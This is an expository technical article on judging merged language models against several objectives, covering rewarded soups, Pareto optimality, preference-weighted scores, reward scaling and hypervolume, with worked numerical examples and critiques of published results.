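# Evaluating merged models against several objectives: Pareto optimality and control by preference weights

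## Merged models, objectives and the Pareto front

Model merging combines the parameters of several trained neural networks into one network, most simply by averaging them. A language model's parameters are the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to write each next word. Developers can train copies of one model for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then average the copies in whatever proportions a user asks for. They can change the proportions later without retraining.

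The objectives are the qualities that users want in a model's output. They often conflict, so a merged model that scores well on one may score badly on another, and there is rarely one best mix for everybody. Researchers therefore judge merged models with ideas from multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of making choices that serve several goals. The central idea is the Pareto front, which is roughly the set of outcomes that nobody can improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

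### Fine-tuning on a reward

Each copy comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned to write. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Third, they have the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust its parameters so that the language model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

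The last step has a weakness. A reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and training that does nothing but raise its score can end in text that scores high and reads badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In place of the bare reward r they optimised

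R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes that answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training does. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty, and β sets the penalty's strength. With β at 0.3, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.69 points of reward. In one test, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a continuation of a book excerpt sounded. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that optimising this reward without limit would produce incoherent text, and they found that looser limits on drift led to higher reward but less natural samples.

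Much reward-based fine-tuning still has this form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective and the same reason for it, that a model may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty has a price, since it also limits how far training can move the model when a large move would be useful, a difficulty that *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) sets out to ease. Some recent methods for training on checkable answers omit the penalty altogether, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which also gives a formula for the ideal result of training with it:

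π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal fine-tuned model is the starting model with its answers reweighted by reward. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, that answer ends up about 28 times as likely as the other at β = 0.3. Training maximised r minus the penalty, so an evaluator who later looks only at r is measuring something slightly different.

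### Why objectives conflict

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, documented a conflict between objectives in question answering. Their model had to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using supplied passages. They trained three reward models. The relevance model penalises irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences, the factuality model checks each sentence for factual errors, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. They fine-tuned the language model on a weighted sum of the three rewards and varied only the relevance weight, keeping factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

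| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments in which the reward model found no error; completeness is a raw score. As the weight on relevance falls, the answers become longer, more complete and less relevant. This is probably because a full answer to an ambiguous question needs background, much of which the relevance reward counts as irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average length on their development questions rose from about 102 to 179, completeness rose from 0.27 to 0.74 and relevance fell from 0.52 to 0.25. The model was copying large amounts of text from the passages. In the table, factuality rises with completeness,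 apparently because answers that draw on the passages contain fewer made-up claims. The researchers read 30 examples by hand and saw the expected pattern in 24.

No row of the table is the correct one. Somebody in a hurry may want the first, a student the last.

### Merging coefficients and preference weights

Wu and colleagues needed a separate training run for every row. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) is the general form of this approach. The developer fixes preference weights μ = (μ₁, …, μₙ), which sum to 1 and express how much each objective counts, and trains a model on the combined reward Σ μᵢ rᵢ. Each new choice of weights requires a new model, and the number of possible settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights in steps of 0.1 for its tests, which gives 11 settings for two objectives and 66 for three.

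Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a much cheaper route. They trained one specialised model per objective, each on its own reward and all from the same starting model, and then averaged the parameters:

θ = Σ λᵢ θᵢ

Each θᵢ is the full list of parameters of one specialised model, and the λᵢ are the merging coefficients. The formula applies to each parameter separately. If a parameter is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.3 in the merged model. Three objectives now take three training runs, and each mix of the resulting models takes almost no extra computation.

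Users choose the preference weights μ, which multiply rewards, to express what matters to them. The merging coefficients λ multiply the models' parameters and are an engineering choice about how to build the merged model. The two are easy to confuse because both are short lists of numbers that usually sum to 1 and both look like "70 per cent helpful", but the formula doesn't require them to be equal. Rame and colleagues originally tried several values of λ on validation samples and kept the one that earned the most of the user's reward, though they added that setting λ = μ also worked in practice. That shortcut became the usual version of a rewarded soup. Xie and colleagues' method, Bone Soup, instead merges models trained on mixtures of rewards and calculates λ from μ, which can make some of the coefficients negative.

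### Why averaging parameters can work at all

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks need not produce a good one. It usually doesn't when the networks start from different random parameters. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, explains much of the problem. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Two networks can therefore learn the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and a plain average then combines unrelated neurons. Fine-tuning both networks from a shared model mostly avoids this, because the earlier training has already determined what each neuron does.

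Linear mode connectivity makes averaging safe. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) counts two models as linearly connected if the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, never rises more than a small tolerance above that of the worse model along the straight line between them in parameter space. It also shows that the loss at the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two models by at most (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. Halving the distance therefore cuts this maximum excess to a quarter. Fine-tuning typically moves parameters only a little, and the KL penalty probably helps limit this movement, although it acts on the model's outputs and not directly on its parameters.

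Rame and colleagues restated the property for rewards. For every objective k, the merged model should earn at least the weighted average of what the specialised models earn:

rₖ(Σ λᵢ θᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢ rₖ(θᵢ)

They offered this as a working hypothesis and found support for it in summarisation, question answering and several other tasks, but noted that it does not hold for models trained from scratch. Later work has mostly been similarly cautious. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that large language models' size and long shared training history make connectivity more likely but do not guarantee it for any given pair. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured the rise in loss between pairs of specialised language models and found that it grew with the length of fine-tuning. The rise stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference length, which the paper attributes to low-rank adaptation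 (LoRA), a fine-tuning technique that restricts how the parameters can change.

Averaging linearly connected models may avoid a sharp drop in performance but still fall short of the best performance those models can provide. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026), models fine-tuned on different tasks looked linearly connected on a mixture of both tasks' data, yet picking the right model for each input still beat merging them.

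### Other ways of accepting weights

Other methods besides merging also accept a user's preference weights at test time. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) uses supervised training on prompts that contain reward values, then puts the desired values into the prompt at test time. MOD, a decoding-time method, keeps the specialised models separate and combines their predictions for each next token (a word or part of one), which takes extra time and memory whenever the system generates text. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single model that takes the preference weights as an input. A useful test has to apply to both merging and these alternatives, so it has to measure the resulting rewards, regardless of how the parameters were produced.

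### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if its average reward is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of reward vectors of all such models. Choosing a dominated model means accepting less reward on at least one objective without gaining any on the others. The choice between two models on the front depends on how much the user values each objective.

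Xie and colleagues use an example small enough to check by hand. A "model" has only two parameters, x and y, and the two rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Each reward is zero at its peak and negative everywhere else. The first peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so these points represent the two specialised models. Merging them with λ = (0.5, 0.5) gives (2, 0).

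| Point | What it is | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | specialised for r₁ | 0 | −20 |
| (3, −1) | specialised for r₂ | −8 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | equal merge of the two | −2 | −5 |
| (1.6, −0.263) | a point off the line between them | −1.96 | −4.13 |
| (2, −0.6) | highest equally weighted sum of rewards | −3.56 | −1.64 |

The merge, (2, 0), meets the connectivity condition comfortably. Its first reward is −2, compared with an average of −4 for the specialised models, and its second is −5, compared with an average of −10. However, the point (1.6, −0.263) dominates it, with a slightly higher first reward and a considerably higher second. The point (2, −0.6) does not dominate the merge, because it is far better on r₂ but worse on r₁. A user who cared mainly about the first objective could reasonably prefer the merge to (2, −0.6).

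The merge falls short of the Pareto front because of the factor 4 in r₂. An error in y lowers the second objective four times as much as an equal error in x, so a good compromise sets y closer to the second objective's optimum and x closer to the first's. Averaging cannot do this because a single coefficient moves x and y together along a straight line. The Pareto-optimal points form a curve that lies below this line and meets it only at the two ends, so every mix that uses both specialised models is dominated by some other point.

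In the example, every pair (x, y) is attainable and the front can be found with algebra. For a language model, nobody knows the true front. Rame and colleagues point out that better data or a better training algorithm could always push it outwards, so they define it relative to what one shared training procedure can reach. In practice, that means comparing merged models with MORLHF models trained under the same conditions.

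An evaluator of such a system must determine whether the set of models it offers is good and whether a user's weights select the right model from that set. Xie and colleagues call these goals Pareto optimality and controllability. A system can achieve either one without the other. For example, it might offer only Pareto-optimal models but give the most verbose one to a user who asked for relevance. The merges in the example have the opposite fault. Moving the coefficients towards (1, 1) raises r₁ and lowers r₂ at every step, as a user who gives more weight to the first objective would expect, but every model along the way is worse on both objectives than some other model.

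## The case for scoring by a preference-weighted sum

Whether a system offers poor models or picks the wrong one from a good set, the user gets less reward on the objectives that matter to them. The simplest way to measure the damage is to take the average rewards of the model that the user received and weight them by the user's own preferences:

g_μ(θ) = Σ μᵢ rᵢ(θ)

Here rᵢ(θ) is the average reward of model θ on objective i over a set of test prompts. Xie and colleagues call the weighted sum the testing reward and use it to measure both Pareto optimality and controllability. If a user puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the model they receive has average rewards of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the testing reward is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

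The argument for the score is strongest when the user's preferences are linear, meaning that an extra point of a reward is worth the same to them however much of it they already have. The user above would be equally happy after giving up 3 points of helpfulness for 7 points of harmlessness, since both are worth 2.1. For this user, g_μ is the utility itself, so any measure that ranks models differently from g_μ will sometimes recommend one that they like less. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning usually assume linear preferences, although Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear functions cannot represent every kind of human preference.

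The score can also compare two models when neither dominates the other. This is the case in the two-parameter example for the equal merge at (2, 0) and the point (2, −0.6). With equal weights, the merge scores −3.5 and the other point −2.6, but the order reverses once the weight on r₁ passes about 0.68. Each user can therefore get a definite answer from the score, and users with different weights may prefer different models.

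### Why the best-scoring model is Pareto-optimal

If every weight is positive, a model with the highest attainable score must be Pareto-optimal. Suppose that θ has the highest score and some attainable model θ′ dominates it. Then rᵢ(θ′) ≥ rᵢ(θ) for every objective, and the inequality is strict for at least one. Multiplying each inequality by its positive weight and adding them gives

Σ μᵢ rᵢ(θ′) > Σ μᵢ rᵢ(θ)

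so θ′ has a higher score than θ, which contradicts the starting assumption. The proof needs nothing from the rewards or the models, and it works equally well for merging, prompting and decoding methods.

The strict inequality can fail when a weight is zero. A user who cares only about helpfulness gives the same score to two equally helpful models, even if one is more harmless and so dominates the other. The proof by Rame and colleagues allows zero weights, so it needs a small correction. Zero weights are common in tests, appearing in 30 of the 66 settings that Xie and colleagues use for three objectives. This probably matters little in practice, because two language models rarely have exactly the same average reward.

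Weighted sums can still miss some Pareto-optimal models, because a model can be Pareto-optimal without having the highest score for any set of weights.

### From one user to every linear user

Rame and colleagues extended the argument to a family of merged models. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the merges cover the Pareto front, meaning that for every reward vector on the front, some λ produces a merged model with exactly those rewards. Under this assumption, for every linear user, some λ produces the best attainable model for that user. The proof is that the user's best model lies on the front, by the argument above, so some merge has the same rewards and therefore the same score.

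If the assumption holds, one specialised model per objective is therefore enough to serve every linear user. The lemma guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. In an image-captioning test by Rame and colleagues, using the user's weights as λ and trying several values of λ each came close to the best score. The rewards were BLEU1 and ROUGE, which measure how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions written by people.

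The covering assumption is a working hypothesis, and it fails in the two-parameter example, where the merges reach the Pareto front only at the two ends. A user who cares about both objectives must therefore lose something. The weighted-sum score can show how much is lost and where.

### Splitting the loss in two

A merge on the line between the two specialised models, with coefficient λ on the first, has rewards r₁ = −8(1 − λ)² and r₂ = −20λ². For a user with μ = (0.5, 0.5), its score is −4(1 − λ)² − 10λ², which is highest at λ = 2/7.

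| Model | r₁ | r₂ | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| best attainable, (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| best merge, λ = 2/7 on the first model | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| merge with λ = μ, (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |

A rewarded soup that copies the user's weights loses 0.9 points in all. About 0.26 of this is a front shortfall: no merge of these two models can do better than −2.86. The remaining 0.64 or so is a mapping shortfall, because a better merge was available and the user's weights did not select it. In general, writing λ(μ) for the coefficients that the system chooses when it receives the weights μ,

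total loss = [max over θ of g_μ(θ) − max over λ of g_μ(θ_λ)] + [max over λ of g_μ(θ_λ) − g_μ(θ_λ(μ))]

The first bracket is the front shortfall and the second is the mapping shortfall. Neither can be negative, because every merge is an attainable model and the system's choice is one of the merges. The same split applies to other methods if λ stands for the setting that selects among their models.

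The example also shows what causes each part of the shortfall. Because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁ is, this user's ideal position is 80 per cent of the way to the second specialised model along y, but only halfway along x. A single coefficient can't match both, and the best compromise is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The remaining mismatch along x and y causes the front shortfall. Setting the coefficient to the user's weight puts the merge at 50 per cent instead, and the distance between 50 and 71 per cent causes the mapping shortfall.

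Rame and colleagues derived the compromise for any pair of quadratic rewards whose parameters act independently of one another, as x and y do here. Let Δ₁ be the amount by which the first specialised model beats the second on r₁, and let Δ₂ be the second model's advantage on r₂. The best coefficient on the second model is

λ₂ = μ₂Δ₂ / (μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂)

In the example, Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20, which gives 5/7 as before. Copying the user's weights is exactly right for every user when the two advantages are equal. Otherwise, a user who puts some weight on both objectives should give the model with the larger advantage a larger share of the merge than copying μ would give it.

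Their Lemma 3 limits the front shortfall under the same conditions. When Δ₁ and Δ₂ both equal Δ, the shortfall is at most

μ₁²μ₂²(M − 1)²Δ / [μ₁μ₂(M − 1)² + M]

where M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to any one parameter. If M = 1, merging loses nothing. For a user with equal weights, the limit is about 3 per cent of Δ at M = 2 and 17 per cent at M = 10. The version for unequal advantages gives a limit of 0.62 in the example, where M = 4, against an actual shortfall of 0.26. For a language model, M is the worst case over billions of parameters, so the limit may be too loose to be informative. It does suggest that merging should work best when the objectives respond to the parameters in similar ways.

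An evaluator can easily measure the mapping shortfall of a real system by building merges at many values of λ, scoring them on one set of prompts, and comparing the best with the system's own choice on another set. Separate prompts matter because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The front shortfall is harder to measure because MORLHF models have to stand in for the best attainable ones. MORLHF training includes a KL penalty and may not fully succeed, so a merge can score higher than the MORLHF model, making the estimated front shortfall negative.

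The split can also help explain an improvement. Xie and colleagues apply the Bone Soup method to the same example. They train two models on mixtures of the rewards, one with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with the weights reversed. An equal merge of these models lies at about (2, −0.58) and scores −2.601. This removes almost all of the 0.9 loss, so both shortfalls must be close to zero for this user.

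### Averaging over many users

A developer who doesn't know who will use the system can average the score over many possible users. Rame and colleagues represented each user by a weight on one of two rewards, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They gave each user the best of 11 merges of two specialised models and averaged the resulting scores. For comparison, they gave each user the best of M separately trained MORLHF-style models, and also averaged over the possible choices of the M training weights. M had to be much larger than 2 for the separately trained models to match the merges.

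The two-parameter example is simple enough that we can repeat the exercise exactly. Each separately trained model below is the best attainable for its preference weights, which are evenly spaced and include the two extremes.

| Models on offer | Average score over all users |
|---|---|
| two specialised models, without merging | −2.86 |
| merges of the two, with λ = μ | −2.33 |
| three separately trained models | −2.09 |
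| merges of the two, with the best λ for each user | −1.98 |
| four separately trained models | −1.95 |
| a separately trained model for every user | −1.83 |

Merging raises the average from −2.86 to −1.98 with no further training, a larger gain than adding a third separate model would give. Adding a fourth is enough to overtake the merges here. More separate models should be needed in the comparison by Rame and colleagues, partly because many of their possible sets of M weights are badly spaced.

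The advantage also depends on choosing λ well. If the system sets λ to the user's weights, the average falls to −2.33, below that of three separately trained models. Rame and colleagues used the best λ for each user, so their comparison excludes the loss from copying the weights. It supports the claim that merging two specialised models can serve a wide range of users, but it is weaker evidence of how well a rewarded soup serves them when it copies their weights.

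### The same score under another name

Many evaluations report an "inner product" or "mean inner product". The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a list of weights and a list of rewards, it is μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + …, which is g_μ. The mean inner product averages g_μ over a grid of weights, such as (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and so on up to (1, 0), using the model that the system supplies for each pair of weights. It includes the mapping shortfall, which an average using the best λ for each user would leave out.

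Although the average inner product is a weighted sum of rewards, researchers often describe it as a measure of how well a model's outputs match the preference weights. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains a single language model that takes the weights into its parameters, and uses the average inner product to measure the "correspondence" between preferences and solutions. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a smaller model to steer each next token according to the weights. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) redesigns that steering model. Both papers describe a higher average inner product as better alignment between preferences and responses. The Bone Soup paper, by Xie and colleagues, notes that the inner product is a weighted sum of rewards but also treats it as a measure of alignment with the weights.

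The second description is misleading, because a system can score well while ignoring the weights. A system that gives every user the same model, with rewards of (3, 3), has a mean inner product of 3. Another system that follows the weights perfectly and delivers rewards of (4μ₁, 4μ₂) has a mean of only 2.8 over the usual 11 settings. If each user's utility is the preference-weighted sum of the rewards, the first system is better for users on average and should score higher, but its score isn't evidence that the weights have any effect.

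Something similar happened in a summarisation test by Xie and colleagues, which used one reward for faithfulness to the source and another for general human preference. The prompting method RiC gave users the most reward overall, with an inner product of 2.03, followed by Bone Soup at 1.89, MOD at 1.17 and the rewarded soup at 1.13. But RiC gave less reliable control, scoring 0.82 on a separate check of whether the rewards rose and fell with the weights, while the other three all scored 1.00.

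Results for helpfulness and harmlessness from the PARM and UniARM papers give a sense of how stable the measure is. Both papers use the same 7-billion-parameter base model, dataset and source of reward models. GenARM, one of the methods they compare, trains a separate steering model for each objective.

| Method | Mean inner product, 2025 tests | Mean inner product, 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 1.40 | 1.61 |
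| MOD | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | 3.58 |

GenARM came last in the 2025 tests but ahead of the rewarded soup in 2026. Its score rose by 0.98 between the two, more than UniARM's lead of 0.83 over PARM. One known difference is that the 2025 tests allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens and the 2026 tests only 512. PARM's lead over the older methods is more convincing than any single figure because it appears in both sets of results. UniARM's lead comes from one set of tests for this base model, although UniARM also led when the same team used the steering models on larger base models.

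### The units of reward

The most serious difficulty for a weighted sum is that rewards have no natural units. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers has no meaningful zero, since adding 5 to every score leaves each comparison unchanged. Adding a constant to a reward raises every model's weighted sum by the same amount at any given weights, so the ranking of models stays the same, but percentage improvements change. Lin and colleagues describe PARM's rise from GenARM's 0.80 to 2.59 as a 223.8 per cent improvement. If both rewards had been one point higher, the rise would have been from 1.80 to 3.59, or 99 per cent. The difference is 1.79 in both cases, which makes it the safer figure to quote.

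Multiplying a reward by a constant is more troublesome because it can change the ranking. At equal weights, the point (2, −0.6) scores −2.6 and beats the merge at (2, 0), which scores −3.5. If an evaluator divides r₂ by 10, the scores become −1.86 and −1.25, and the merge wins even though neither model has changed. Cutting the user's weight on r₂ to a tenth and leaving r₁ alone would have the same effect on the ranking, so a weight of 0.5 means little until somebody has fixed the units.

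The proof of Pareto optimality and Lemma 1 still hold when the rewards are rescaled, because dominance depends only on which reward is higher. Rescaling can change which model scores best, but that model is always on the Pareto front. Rescaling therefore affects only comparisons between models that represent different trade-offs. The usual solution is to normalise the rewards to a common scale before applying the weights, but this always requires an assumption about how much a point on one objective is worth in points on another.

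In their captioning tests, Rame and colleagues set each normalised reward to 1 for the starting model and 0 for the worst model in the comparison. This assumes that falling from the starting model to the worst one is equally bad on every objective. It also makes the scale depend on which models are compared, so adding one very bad model can change the ranking of the others. For image generation, they normalised rewards before training. They kept the better-scoring half of a sample of 10,000 generated images, then rescaled the rewards so that this half had a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. This assumes that the gap between a barely acceptable image and an average one matters equally for each reward, and that the sample resembles what users will ask for. Standardising, which subtracts a reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation, treats a typical amount of variation on each objective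 as equally important.

Another option is to choose a measure with the same limits for every objective. In some tests Zhong and colleagues replaced raw rewards with accuracy, the share of labelled answer pairs on which training had favoured the answer that people preferred. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, but a percentage point of harmlessness need not be worth a percentage point of helpfulness. The choice of measure also has a large effect on how big the gap between two methods looks. Panacea beat a rewarded soup by 14.27 to 11.26 on raw rewards and by 0.639 to 0.632 on accuracy. Those two tests used the same starting model but different training methods. In a three-objective test based on training loss, Panacea scored −0.42 and the soup −0.58. These scores can rank the two methods within each test, but the sizes of the gaps can't be compared across tests.

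The formula for the best coefficient suggests a scale designed for merging, which divides each reward by Δᵢ, the advantage of its own specialised model. In the two-parameter example, this divides r₁ by 8 and r₂ by 20. At equal weights, the equal merge then scores −0.25 and the point (2, −0.6) scores −0.264, so their ranking reverses. The mapping shortfall vanishes for every user, but at equal weights a front shortfall of about 0.025 remains on the new scale. Equal weights on this scale correspond to raw weights of about 0.71 and 0.29, and suit a user who considers the change from one specialised model to the other equally important on both objectives. A developer can therefore remove a mapping shortfall by changing either the merging coefficients or the meaning of the weights, but only changing the coefficients gives a better model to a user who meant equal weights on the raw rewards.

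## The case for scoring the whole set of trade-offs

A weighted sum requires weights, and a developer usually doesn't know which weights future users will choose. Averaging over many possible users still requires guessing how common each kind of user is. Some researchers therefore prefer to judge the whole set of models without assuming any weights. They consider a set good if it contains a strong model for every reasonable compromise between the objectives, so that users can pick the one they like.

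Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MAP* for offering practitioners several Pareto-optimal merges instead of one. They point out that most merging methods try to raise the unweighted average score across tasks, which in effect assumes that the user has no preference between them. A hospital that specialises in certain diseases, however, might want a merged model that excels on those and is adequate on the rest.

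Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, add that users may find it hard to put their preferences into numbers even when asked. They distinguish a-priori methods, which need the weights before producing a model, from a-posteriori methods, which produce a varied set of models for the user to choose from afterwards. By this classification, rewarded soups, RiC and MORLHF are all a-priori methods.

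### Hypervolume

The usual score for a whole set is its hypervolume. With two objectives, each model is a point on a chart whose coordinates are its average rewards. The evaluator chooses a reference point with low rewards on both objectives and draws a rectangle from it to each model. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once. With more objectives the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume:

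HV(S) = volume of the union, over all y in S, of [z₁, y₁] × … × [zₙ, yₙ]

Here S is the set of reward vectors and z is the reference point.

For example, three models with rewards (2, 6), (4, 4) and (7, 1) have a hypervolume of 23, measured from a reference point of (0, 0). Between 0 and 2 on the first objective, the tallest rectangle has a height of 6, which gives an area of 12. The height is 4 between 2 and 4, which adds 8, and 1 between 4 and 7, which adds 3. A fourth model at (3, 3) would add nothing because (4, 4) dominates it, but one at (5, 3) would add 2.

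Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele used hypervolume in 1999 to compare evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions together, so they return a set of answers, and comparing the algorithms requires a score for a whole set.

Mukherjee and colleagues offer an interpretation of the hypervolume when every score lies between 0 and 1 and the reference point is zero. It is the fraction of points in the unit square (or cube) that at least one model matches or beats on every objective. Each point can represent a user's minimum requirements, such as at least 0.6 for helpfulness and at least 0.7 for harmlessness. The hypervolume is then the chance that the set contains a model acceptable to a user whose requirements are random. The measure needs no preference weights, but it assumes that users are equally likely to have any combination of minimum requirements.

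The arbitrary units of reward also affect hypervolume comparisons less than weighted-sum comparisons. If an evaluator doubles one reward, along with the reference point's value for it, every area doubles and the ranking of sets stays the same. Zhong and colleagues multiplied their reward models' outputs by 5 to match another group's. This makes a two-objective hypervolume 25 times as large but doesn't change the ratio between two methods' hypervolumes.

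### Better sets and larger hypervolumes

Dominance extends from single models to sets. Set A is better than set B if, for every model in B, some model in A is at least as good on every objective, and the reverse is not true. Users who want more of each reward then lose nothing by choosing from A, whatever trade-offs they prefer.

Hypervolume's main merit is that it is consistent with this relation. If A is better than B, each of B's rectangles fits inside one of A's, so A covers everything that B covers. A also contains at least one model that nothing in B matches, and the corner of that model's rectangle adds area that B doesn't cover. A therefore has the larger hypervolume, provided that this model exceeds the reference point on every objective. Otherwise, its rectangle has no area.

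A set can have a larger hypervolume than another without being better. Many pairs of sets are incomparable, because each contains a model that the other can't match, yet one will usually have a larger hypervolume. If set A has a larger hypervolume than set B, an evaluator can conclude only that B is not better than A.

Adding more scores of the same type doesn't solve this. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) proves that no finite combination of indicators that each score one set at a time can always determine which of two sets is better, or whether either is. Roughly, this is because a set may contain a continuous range of trade-offs, as a family of merges does, and there are then more possible sets than a fixed list of numbers can tell apart. An evaluator who has the reward vectors for two finite sets can avoid the problem by comparing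 the sets model by model.

### Hypervolume for language models

Zhong and colleagues made hypervolume the primary metric for Panacea, their single model with preference weights inserted into its parameters. With two rewards and reinforcement learning, Panacea scored 915 on one starting model, compared with 517 for a rewarded soup, and 840 on another, compared with 519. They also trained models to answer in several styles, such as humorous, philosophical or concise, and scored them by training loss.

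| Number of styles | Rewarded soup | Panacea | Ratio | Equivalent gain per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 | 28% |

Zhong and colleagues describe the result for ten styles as an order of magnitude better and conclude that Panacea's advantage grows with the number of objectives. Much of that growth comes from how hypervolume is calculated. If every model's margin over the reference point is multiplied by c on each of n objectives, the hypervolume is multiplied by cⁿ. A twelvefold lead with ten objectives therefore corresponds to margins only about 28 per cent larger (last column). Because 0.01 is a rounded figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 23 to 38 per cent. Panacea is clearly ahead in all four tests, but its lead per objective seems to stop growing after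 five objectives.

Mukherjee and colleagues went further and trained models to maximise hypervolume directly. Their method is called HaM. For two models with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), and a reference point of zero, the training target is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) × min(b₁, b₂)

The first two terms are the areas of the two rectangles, so increasing them improves each model. The last term, the overlap, is subtracted, so training also pushes the two models towards different trade-offs. If each model trained separately, two of them might end up nearly identical. The general formula has a term for every possible group of models, so the five models that Mukherjee and colleagues used require 31 terms. To save memory, the five share almost all their parameters and differ only in the final layer.

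The scores in this formula are based on likelihoods rather than average rewards. Each depends on how likely the model is to produce the answers in a fixed dataset, with high-reward answers counting for more. HaM therefore maximises the hypervolume of these scores, which is meant to raise the rewards of newly written answers as well.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM on models of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, with pairs of objectives such as harmlessness and humour, and with one group of three. They compared its front with those of RiC and of models trained separately on fixed weighted sums. HaM's front dominated the other front in 16 of the 24 comparisons. However, each point on their charts shows one model's result on one cluster of similar prompts, so a model may be on the front because its cluster was easy. Averages over all the prompts would be stronger evidence. The team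 also left out rewarded soups because RiC had beaten that method in earlier work, but in later tests by Xie and colleagues, RiC had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups in only one of three.

### The reference point

Every hypervolume depends on a chosen reference point, and the choice can reverse a result. Suppose one developer offers a single balanced model with rewards (4, 4), and another offers two extreme models with rewards (1, 9) and (9, 1).

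| Reference point | {(4, 4)} | {(1, 9), (9, 1)} |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 × 4 = 16 | 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 |
| (1, 1) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 |

With the reference point at (0, 0), the extreme pair scores slightly higher. With it at (1, 1), the extreme pair scores zero, because each extreme model equals the reference point on one objective and so its rectangle has no area. Moving the reference point down and to the left generally favours extreme models, and moving it up and to the right favours balanced ones.

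Neither answer is right for every user. A user with linear preferences always gets a weighted sum of at least 5 from the better of the two extreme models, and only 4 from the balanced one. Using the reference point (1, 1) therefore leads to a result that every such user would reject. But a user who needs at least 3 on both objectives can use only the balanced model.

Recent papers choose the reference point in several ways. Zhong and colleagues require only a fixed point that every solution dominates. Mukherjee and colleagues use the zero of their normalised scale. *APEX* (2026) presents a method for training an image generator on four rewards at once, which measure text legibility, human preference, freedom from distortion and aesthetic appeal. It uses two reference points. For the main results, the point is the base model's performance before this training, so that the hypervolume directly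 reflects what the training gained. To follow progress during training, the paper uses a lower point based on early performance, which is meant to keep large initial improvements from inflating the figures.

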